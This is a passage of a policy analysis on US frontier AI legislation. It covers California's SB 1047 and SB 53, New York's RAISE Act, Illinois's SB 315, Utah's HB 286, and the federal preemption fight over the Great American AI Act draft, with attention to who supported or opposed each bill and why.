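The economic explanation depends as much on the positions of organisations as on those of politicians. In early 2025, the White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan, after a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the 10,068 comments the government published. They read 45 closely and used a language model to classify all the comments.

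Their main findings by type of organisation were:

| Type | Typical position |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies and internet platforms | Faster development with little regulation; Anthropic was an exception in advocating safety |
| Established suppliers of business technology | American leadership and light regulation, with more emphasis on responsible use |
| Venture capital firms | Strongly in favour of faster development |
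| Civil society, including universities | Trust, safety, civil liberties and copyright; generally open to rules that reduce risk |

Industry and civil society therefore wanted different things, but companies also disagreed with each other. The results describe opinions in March 2025 and can go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI belonged to a group that mostly wanted speed, but about eighteen months later it publicly backed compulsory audits.

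The researchers labelled the comments by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash definitions of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" and "Safety Advocate", and asking it to choose the two that best fitted each comment. They first compared its labels with those of an OpenAI model, which matched about 99 per cent of the time on type of organisation and about 85 per cent on outlook. They then refined the instructions and removed 485 comments without useful policy content, which left 9,583.

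Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. The definitions also overlap. For example, "containment" appears as a typical phrase for both safety advocates and "National Security Hawks". The model was instructed to put comments about American leadership in international competition into the national security group. A company that mentioned China mainly to argue against regulation could be put in that group too, which would hide its economic interest.

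The way organisations were categorised is a bigger problem. "Big Tech" contained only sixteen named companies. "Civil society" contained individuals, charities, universities, governments, every trade association and all large companies outside the technology sector. It therefore grouped The Leadership Conference, which wants stronger civil rights rules, with JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and Chamber of Progress, which campaigned against SB 1047 for the technology industry.

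Counting trade associations as civil society blurs the division that the economic explanation concerns. If these associations mostly share their members' views, the true gap between the two sides is probably wider than the reported one. The position of large companies outside technology is harder to guess. A bank that buys AI systems may want its suppliers to undergo audits, much as the police chiefs in Colorado wanted clear rules before buying more facial recognition.

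The labels also describe general outlooks, not positions on particular duties. An organisation that cares about safety may still oppose a compute threshold, and one that wants faster development may accept incident reporting. Because the comments don't record anyone's party, they can show that commenters with different interests disagree, but not whether this division is deeper than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

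### Voters and members of Congress

Voters' views on AI policy seem to have become more closely linked to party. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI, but party was not significantly linked to how important people thought AI governance was. They also cite more recent research that found party divisions over AI governance were growing by 2025.

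Lau and colleagues describe an NBC exit poll from the 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two issues, so the answers don't show what voters thought of audits.

Even a poll on a single duty can mislead, because people often like the parts of a law more than the whole. A voter might want Alder to report the theft of its model but oppose a new agency that could stop Alder from releasing one. If the package does both, the voter has to decide which matters more. Republicans and Democrats could also respond very differently to the same audit depending on whether a poll says "independent experts" or "federal inspectors" would carry it out.

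A conjoint experiment would be a better test. Researchers show each person pairs of imaginary bills whose features vary at random, and ask which bill the person prefers. With two options each for the threshold, the reporting deadline, the auditor, the power to suspend a model and the treatment of state law, there are 32 possible packages. No one has to judge all 32, because with enough respondents the researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a bill's appeal to supporters of each party. They could also name a Democratic or Republican sponsor at random, to find out whether people respond to the policy or to the sponsor's party.

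In November 2026, a cross-party group in Congress launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a small sign of continued cooperation. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it has more than two dozen members. They want to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and plan to help write and advance bills. After a serious malfunction or breach, the caucus would use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and inform Congress's response.

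Members give up very little by joining a caucus. State votes on AI became more partisan even though the House has had an AI caucus since 2017 and the Senate since 2019. The new caucus would be stronger evidence of lasting agreement if its Republican members voted for a package that their party's leaders opposed.

The FRONTIER Act may provide such a vote. Besides changing how the bill treats state laws, Lori Trahan's revision would widen incident reporting. Politico reports that it would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte's reluctance to sign on fits the finding that Republicans are warier of stronger tools, but he may equally object to what the bill would do to state law. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws doesn't show whether support for these measures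 follows party lines, since it decided who could regulate rather than what the rules should be.

### Which explanation fits, and what would settle it

No single explanation fits everything. The table gives the best match for each kind of evidence and the main reason to doubt it.

| Evidence | Best match | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| California votes on SB 53 | Cross-party only while new | The text changed between votes |
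| State roll calls, 2019–2022 | Cross-party only while new | Few votes each year |
| Survey of state legislators | Durable agreement on mild duties, party division on government power | Small sample and 2% response rate |
| Colorado and Idaho laws | Economic interests | Subject and witnesses changed too |
| Local officials, 2022–2023 | Durable agreement | General question, and the surveys end in 2023 |
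| Comments on the AI Action Plan | Economic interests | No party data, and blurred categories |

It seems most plausible that many people in both parties would accept disclosure and risk assessment, and that party matters more the more power a bill gives government. Business interests then affect how many Republicans act on that view. This is a conjecture, because most of the evidence predates the packages or concerns other uses of AI.

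Researchers could test this most directly by comparing final votes on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by party, counting the members who did not vote, and recording what each bill required at the time of the vote. If Republican support fell while the duties stayed the same, the novelty explanation would become more plausible. If it rose and fell with the strength of the duties, the policy tool would be the better explanation.

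One way to test the economic explanation is to compare legislators of the same party and similar ideology whose districts or donors have different stakes in AI. If Republicans with ties to frontier developers supported audits while those with ties to venture investors opposed them, party could not explain the difference. Donations alone would not prove influence, since companies often give to politicians who already agree with them.

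New cases should arrive in 2027. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Parinandi and colleagues found weak evidence that such control makes AI laws more likely. If one of these states passed a package with only Democratic votes, that would add little evidence about whether support follows party lines, because the majority would not need other votes. A contested vote in a Republican legislature, without a White House letter to influence it, would be much more informative.

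## How changes in the state bills changed who supported them

If resistance grows with the power a bill gives to government, weakening a bill's duties should win over some opponents. The state bills allow a rough test of this, because legislators rewrote the same kind of package several times between 2024 and 2026. The best comparison is between Scott Wiener's two California bills, SB 1047 and the later SB 53. Both went to the same governor, and many of the same organisations lobbied on both, but SB 53 required much less of developers.

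### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have regulated how companies built their largest models as well as what they disclosed. As of June 2024, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, according to a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Before training the model, Alder would have needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written plan giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2028, Alder would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing or using the model. Companies that rent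 out large computing clusters would have had to ask customers whether they planned to train such a model.

The Attorney General could have asked a court to shut a model down or delete its weights, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If Alder had spent $200 million excluding labour, it could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

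### Who took sides in 2024

The committee listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two organisations on each side whose position depended on amendments. Most supporters were AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. SEIU California, which represents service workers, was the only union among them.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice were mainly concerned with AI's dangers. Economic Security Project Action wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill and relied on anonymous supporters for its account, suggests that someone made a deal to combine the two aims. Some supporters may therefore have backed the package for the cheap computing.

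Most of the opponents were trade associations, including some with little obvious stake in frontier AI, such as those for land title companies and fuel retailers. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition, objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. It also said that developers could face criminal penalties, and liability for misuse they had failed to foresee. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would help the companies already in the lead by treating models built on existing ones more leniently than entirely new ones.

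*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons.

Researchers disagreed about the bill. CalChamber (2024) publicised a statement in which academics from several University of California campuses called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported the bill, and Bengio described it as "a bare minimum for effective regulation".

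### What the August amendments changed

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that the Los Angeles Times (2024) described as making the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. The most important one replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Alder's plan no longer had to provide some assurance of the result, but Alder had to act as a careful developer would, even if that didn't guarantee safety. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers already owe a similar duty under negligence law.

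Other amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The legislature also dropped a proposed regulatory division. Researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developer, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

Anthropic suggested changes to the bill and announced measured support after the legislature adopted some of them. This is the clearest case of amendments changing a position, because the company stated its conditions first and changed its position within weeks. But it was already sympathetic to the bill, having accepted the main premise that serious misuse could be only one to three years away.

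The trade associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. On 23 August, a coalition including CCIA (2024) called it "broken at its core" and asked for a national approach. Google and Meta also remained critical. Kohler notes that some safety advocates thought the amendments had weakened the bill.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed SB 1047, in a letter that Astral Codex Ten read as mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which the bill would have addressed. Elon Musk supported the bill too, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it, so both AI laboratories and researchers were divided.

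### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a state law might be necessary if Congress did nothing, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so a law covering only the largest could give people a false sense of security. He thought the bill should have considered whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do.

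Newsom's objection about size when he vetoed SB 1047 does not fit his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which exempted even more developers from the main duties. His request for evidence is easier to reconcile with signing SB 53, because he had commissioned an expert report in the meantime.

Astral Codex Ten dismisses Newsom's veto message and blames lobbying by his wealthy allies, such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. The account comes from a supporter of the bill and offers no direct evidence that Conway changed the decision. It also cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent. If the poll is accurate, public hostility probably does not explain the veto.

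### How the expert report led to SB 53

Newsom assigned the report to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had been one of SB 1047's best-known critics, arguing that its shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Her role probably made the report harder for other opponents to dismiss.

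The group published its conclusions in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments, and gave as a reason that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about cancer. It also proposed compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, better protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluation.

Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on these recommendations. The original bill was much smaller, and in July its title still mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The unanimous Senate vote in May therefore came before he added the main transparency duties. Senators who voted no in September may never have supported the package, which weakens the case that a consensus had broken down.

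The table compares SB 1047 in June 2024 with SB 53 in July and September 2025. The July details come from Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, and the September details come from the same committee's later analysis.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Developer sets its own standards and publishes them | Same, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
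| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer discloses whether it can | No separate duty |
| Theft of model weights | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days, if someone dies or is hurt |
| Internal-use risk assessments | No separate publication duty | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Outside audit | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual check against the developer's own plan, from 2030 | None |
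| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of development cost | $10 million | $1 million |

The bill's incident rules became much narrower between July and September. If an intruder copied Alder's weights and nobody was injured, the July text would have required a report and the September text would not. SB 1047 had also counted events that only increased the risk of a disaster. The narrower rules were a substantial concession, because a regulator can learn from such near misses before anyone gets hurt.

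The definition of catastrophic risk became stricter. The July text covered risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final text lowered the figure to 50.

The legislature followed only some of the expert working group's advice. In July the committee added an audit requirement because the working group had endorsed outside assessment, but delayed it until 2030 so that enough auditors could set up in business. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added the requirement despite the industry's objections. By September the bill no longer required audits. It still included the revenue test, although the working group had advised against general measures of company size.

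### Who moved between the two California bills

By September 2025 SB 53 had 56 names on its list of supporters, or 54 if Encode's three entries count as one. It had five outright opponents and four organisations that would drop their opposition if the legislature amended the bill. The table compares these positions with those on SB 1047. Positions marked with an asterisk come from Kohler and date from August or September 2024.

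| Organisation | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measured support* | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed* | Not listed |
| CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, Insights Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Opposed | Opposed |
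| BSA, a software industry association | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| Eleven other business organisations | Opposed | Not listed |

The overall direction fits the idea that lighter duties reduce opposition. Four of the nineteen original opponents softened their position. Eleven were no longer listed, which may mean they were satisfied or had other priorities that year. BSA, however, seems to have become more hostile even though the bill was weaker. The committee warned that some organisations might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments.

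In 2024, CalChamber's coalition wrote to object to regulating models at all and to the possibility of criminal liability. In their letters a year later, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, more flexible reporting deadlines and better protection for trade secrets. They no longer mentioned criminal liability, which the 2025 bill did not include. They still worried that developers would be held responsible for models that other people had modified.

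The associations also complained that SB 53 covered too few companies. Citing China's DeepSeek and the expert report, they wrote that small developers could also build dangerous models, so the law should depend on a model's risk, not its owner's revenue. This argument was close to Newsom's reason for the veto, which Astral Codex Ten had claimed nobody actually believed. The associations may have been sincere, or they may have realized that a law covering many more companies would draw many more opponents.

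In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic welcomed a bill based on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It noted that it and other leading developers already published safety policies, which the law would make mandatory. It also feared that, without a law, companies might cut back their voluntary programmes to compete.

Anthropic joined the list of supporters between July and September, when the legislature also removed the audits. The removal may not be why Anthropic joined, since the letter praises features that the bill already had in July, and Anthropic later proposed compulsory outside evaluation itself. CalChamber and its allied trade associations were formally "opposed unless amended" both before and after the removal.

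The content of SB 53 does not easily explain why many of its new supporters backed it. They include Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and several other groups concerned with children, none of which had been on the 2024 list. The bill contained no duties specifically about children. Growing alarm about chatbots or better organising by the sponsors would explain their support more easily.

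CalCompute may explain some of the rest. The plan was to house it at the University of California if possible, and the consortium designing it would include four representatives from universities and research laboratories and three from labour organisations. The University of California, the state labour federation and a council of ironworkers all supported SB 53. They may also have wanted safer AI, but CalCompute gave them a practical reason to support the bill even if they were indifferent to safety plans.

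After the veto of SB 1047, supporters argued about whether to try a narrower bill or a wider alliance. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Astral Codex Ten, suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces and warned safety advocates against joining forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation. SB 53 combined both strategies, as it was narrower and less demanding than SB 1047 and had broader support.

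### New York's compromise and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act reached Governor Kathy Hochul while California was still amending SB 53. As passed, it protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and barred certain releases. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, far above SB 53's limit.

The version that became law in December 2025 was closer to California's SB 53. It dropped the ban on releases but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 has.

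The compromise did not satisfy the RAISE Act's most determined opponents. The super PAC Leading the Future still campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his 2026 congressional primary. These opponents may have cared less about the final text than about discouraging other legislators from proposing similar laws, in which case no amendment would have won them over.

Illinois's SB 315 then added the annual independent audits that California had dropped from SB 53. These audits begin two years earlier than California's would have.

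The audit in Illinois's SB 315 is milder than the one in California's SB 1047 of 2024. SB 1047 would have made an auditor's certificate a condition of release. Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied, and an unfavourable report does not automatically keep a model off the market. Supporters of stricter rules can call this a first step, and developers can accept it as a check on promises they have already made.

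The companies' views had also changed by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported outside audits in 2026, but under a national law. One audit for the whole country costs a company less than separate audits for several states, so their support for federal audits doesn't show that they welcomed the one in Illinois.

### Voluntary standards and registered auditors

California has also considered less direct ways of checking developers. SB 813, by the Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, would set up panels of AI experts, academics and government officials to write safety standards and to certify and monitor developers. A new state commission would oversee the panels. The Senate approved the bill with votes from both parties and sent it to the Assembly, according to *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Jerry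 McNerney. The bill, also called the Voluntary AI Standards Act, differs from SB 53 mainly in being voluntary.

SB 813 could produce more demanding standards than SB 53, because under SB 53 each developer writes its own. But participation in SB 813 is voluntary, so if the panel required a difficult pathogen test that Alder expected to fail, Alder could go without the certificate unless its customers or insurers insisted on one.

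People who expect expert panels to adapt faster than legislators, as Samuel Hammond expects of private verifiers, have reason to like this design. So do laboratories that already test carefully, since they could earn a certificate that less careful competitors lack. Safety groups that want every developer audited have reason to object, since the developers that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer. Their objection would be stronger if certification protected developers from lawsuits, because injured people would then depend on the panel having set a high enough standard.

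AB 1405 would create a state registry for AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, presented the bill at an April 2025 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The registry would help Alder find a reputable auditor, but it wouldn't determine who must hire one.

A safety group could therefore support AB 1405 as preparation for mandatory audits and oppose SB 813 as a substitute for them. A laboratory that wanted audits to stay voluntary could oppose AB 1405 and support SB 813, because it would be free to decline certification by the panels. People who agree that outside checks are useful can still disagree about these bills if they expect different laws to follow.

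### A Republican sponsor in Utah

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 tested whether a package of this kind could win support in Utah, a Republican state. It used the same size thresholds and reporting deadline as SB 53 but went further in protecting children. According to Broadband Breakfast, developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would have had to publish a child protection plan if minors were likely to use the chatbots. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

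A House committee approved the bill without dissent, which suggests that Republicans could accept duties like California's when a Republican proposed them. The child protection plan may have helped, since conservative family groups care strongly about the subject, but the vote does not show which provision appealed to members.

The White House then called HB 286 "an unfixable bill" in its letter. A sponsor can lower fines that a critic thinks are too high, but calling the whole bill unfixable left Fiefia nothing to negotiate over. The letter is the most likely reason the bill died in the Senate, though senators might have rejected it anyway.

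On 23 June 2026 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. His win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily, but not that Utah Republicans want frontier AI laws. Fiefia was also known for a law that lets people move their social media data between services, and local issues often decide primaries.

### How much the provisions explain

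The table sets the main changes in the bills against the changes in support.

| Change in the bill | Change in support | Evidence that the provision mattered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 adopts "reasonable care" and other amendments | Anthropic moves to measured support; trade associations stay opposed; some safety advocates are disappointed | Strong for Anthropic, which had asked for changes |
| SB 53 drops the shutdown duty, release bar and heavy fines | Anthropic supports it; four trade associations soften | Moderate; letters refer to the lighter approach, but a year had passed |
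| SB 53 drops audits | The main trade associations' formal position stays the same | Weak |
| SB 53 raises its revenue threshold to $500 million | Trade associations complain that it exempts risky developers | Mixed; smaller firms gain an exemption |
| RAISE drops its release bar | Leading the Future still campaigns against its sponsor | Weak |
| SB 315 adds annual audits | Illinois enacts it; OpenAI and Anthropic support federal audits in 2026 | Unclear; company views were changing anyway |
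| HB 286 includes a child protection plan | A House committee backs it unanimously; the White House opposes it | Unclear |

The strongest evidence comes from changes within a few weeks, when little else was different. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53, a year later, gives weaker evidence because in between, the expert report appeared, public concern about chatbots grew, and more developers adopted safety policies. Alder might support SB 53 because it was less demanding than SB 1047, or because Alder had since hired the staff to comply.

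Other differences also complicate comparisons between states. Hochul and Newsom may have wanted different concessions, and Illinois's legislators could learn from both earlier laws. New incidents mattered more in 2026 than before. The Hugging Face breach may explain part of OpenAI's later support for audits, but it cannot explain anything that happened in California in 2025.

The level of support for a bill also affects its content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the legislature narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Sponsors have little reason to make concessions when they already have enough votes, but may make large ones when a veto is likely. A bill can then gain supporters as it gets weaker, even if those supporters would have joined without the concessions.

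OpenAI's shift is the hardest to explain by lighter duties. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but two years later backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, which in some respects would give government more power, including the power to suspend a model's development. Its original complaint was that California was regulating dangers the federal government should handle. Some developers may care as much about which government makes the rules as about how strict the rules are.

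## Why federal preemption divides the supporters

People who largely agree on what the rules should require also disagree about which government should make them. Jay Obernolte, OpenAI and Public Citizen all support outside audits of the largest developers, but they disagree about whether a state may require more than Congress does.

Full preemption overrides every state law on the same matter, including stricter ones, while floor preemption overrides only weaker ones. If Congress includes no preemption clause, courts generally set aside a state law only when it conflicts with the federal one, such as when a company can't obey both.

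### One audit rule under three kinds of federal law

Suppose federal law requires Alder to have an audit every year, as the FRONTIER Act would, and a state requires one every six months. Each audit costs $2 million, and the state counts the federal audit as one of the two it requires each year. The table adds a second state that requires an audit only every two years.

| State rule | Full preemption | Floor preemption | No preemption |
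|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | One audit a year, $2 million | Two audits a year, $4 million | Two audits a year, $4 million |
| Every two years | One audit a year; state rule displaced | One audit a year; state rule displaced | One audit a year; state rule stays in force |

A federal floor has the same result as no preemption in the stricter state, because Alder can obey both the federal and state laws by having two audits. The two options differ only in the laxer state, where Alder might still have to file that state's paperwork without preemption.

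The extra audit would catch problems sooner. If Alder skipped its pathogen test just after an audit, a yearly auditor might take almost twelve months to find out, and a six-monthly auditor about half that. Alder has one safety plan for the whole country, so people in other states would benefit too. But one state legislature would then decide how often a national company must hire auditors, whatever Congress preferred.

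The cost rises quickly if states don't accept each other's audits. Three strict states that each insisted on their own auditor would require six audits a year, and the federal audit would bring the total to seven, at a combined cost of $14 million. Congress could cut the number back to two by making states accept any audit that met the federal standard.

### The vote against a moratorium

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The shares of Republicans and Democrats who voted to remove it differed by about 2 percentage points.

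According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the moratorium would have replaced most state AI laws with "essentially nothing." A senator might have voted to remove it to let states audit developers, to protect children from chatbots, or to defend state governments' powers. Voting for any of these reasons would not commit a senator to supporting a compute threshold or a 72-hour reporting deadline.

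The moratorium's opponents were just as varied. Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), said they included social conservatives, parents' rights groups and medical professionals. State attorneys general from both parties also opposed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

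The vote also did not show whether senators would accept preemption in a law that regulated developers, because the moratorium included no such regulation. Opponents of preemption still kept citing the result. When Republicans tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that November, lawmakers called the vote a "clear, bipartisan message" in a letter published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025).

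### The executive order and the White House framework

After Congress dropped the ban from the defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

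An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out, so the task force has to persuade judges. Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before any judge rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. But the old law was already controversial, so Colorado might have rewritten it anyway.

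In a legislative framework sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a national standard. It said the framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States", in a statement quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). That seems to rule out a federal floor, because a floor lets states differ. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, welcomed it.

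A week later six senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the executive order from taking effect, and five House members introduced a companion bill. All eleven were Democrats. Republicans had voted almost unanimously to remove Congress's own moratorium, but none of them sponsored either bill to overrule Trump. Sponsorship only weakly predicts how members would vote, but the lack of Republican sponsors suggests that Republicans find it harder to oppose preemption when the president has personally ordered it.

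The administration's efforts had not produced a uniform national standard by June 2026. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would require a compromise between the parties.

### What the June draft offered each side

Obernolte and Lori Trahan attempted that compromise on 4 June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page text published for comment before its formal introduction. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted new duties for developers. In return, Trahan accepted broad preemption, though she had long wanted more oversight of AI.

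The draft's main safety duties would have applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), these developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to audits. Federally licensed verifiers would have judged whether the companies were reducing catastrophic risk enough. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, up from its current budget of $15 million.

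In return, for three years no state could have enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. How much a developer gains from this exchange depends on how many state laws it expects. If Alder expected only the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, it would gain little from preemption. If it expected twenty more states to pass packages with different audits and deadlines, it could gain a lot by accepting one set of federal duties instead.

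The software association BSA opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California but supported the federal draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft's duties were in some respects heavier than SB 53's, so preemption is a likely reason for BSA's support.

Bullock argues that the public would gain too, because federal duties would be more effective than similar state ones. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them, so he expects lenient auditors to win business. A federal agency could license auditors, withdraw the licences of careless ones and set a minimum quality for safety plans. xAI satisfies California's law with a plan that Bullock calls barebones, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand a better one.

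Bullock also worries about what the government will do without a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks a statute with clear procedures would be better than such improvised orders. But his argument depends on the Commerce Department enforcing the law well, and he acknowledges that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

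### How far the June draft would have reached

Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption clause covered much more than catastrophic risk. "Development" included training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, meaning it would replace their duties with similar federal ones. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could preempt all three. Residents of those states would have similar protections, but their legislatures would lose the power to strengthen them.

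The clause might have displaced laws on other subjects without replacement. Bullock thought it would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It was less clear whether it would displace state laws on children's chatbots. Those laws regulate a finished product, but a court might treat one as a rule about development if Alder could obey it only by retraining its model.

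In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect of a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court found that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Bullock expects judges to look at the practical effect of AI laws too.

His solution was "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state law only on the subjects the federal law covers. He predicted that most AI safety advocates, and some child-safety groups, would then support the bill or stop opposing it.

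### Who rejected the June draft

In a letter published by Demand Progress, more than 130 organisations wrote that Congress "should not have to buy" transparency with a ban on state regulation. They asked for "a strong federal floor" that states could build on, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026).

The service workers' union SEIU signed that letter, according to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticised the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements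 in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and, with other organisations, collected thousands of petitions there.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from House Democrats. The co-chairs of their AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. One of them, Ted Lieu, had earlier led a bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte. The commission also said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that few other bills in Congress tried to.

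On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. The letter doesn't list the signatories' parties, but the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Republicans were 48 per cent of the signatories, not far below their share of all state legislators.

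The signatories chose to sign and make up less than 3 per cent of state legislators, so they are not a representative sample. Twenty-eight came from Vermont and seventeen from Illinois. California had one, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and Texas and Florida had none.

The lawmakers wrote about children, workers, artists, consumers' privacy and data centres. Like the child-safety groups, they cited social media as a warning. Their claim that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework" to replace them was only partly right. The draft had no federal replacement for state laws on copyright or discrimination, but it did contain duties similar to those in state frontier safety laws.

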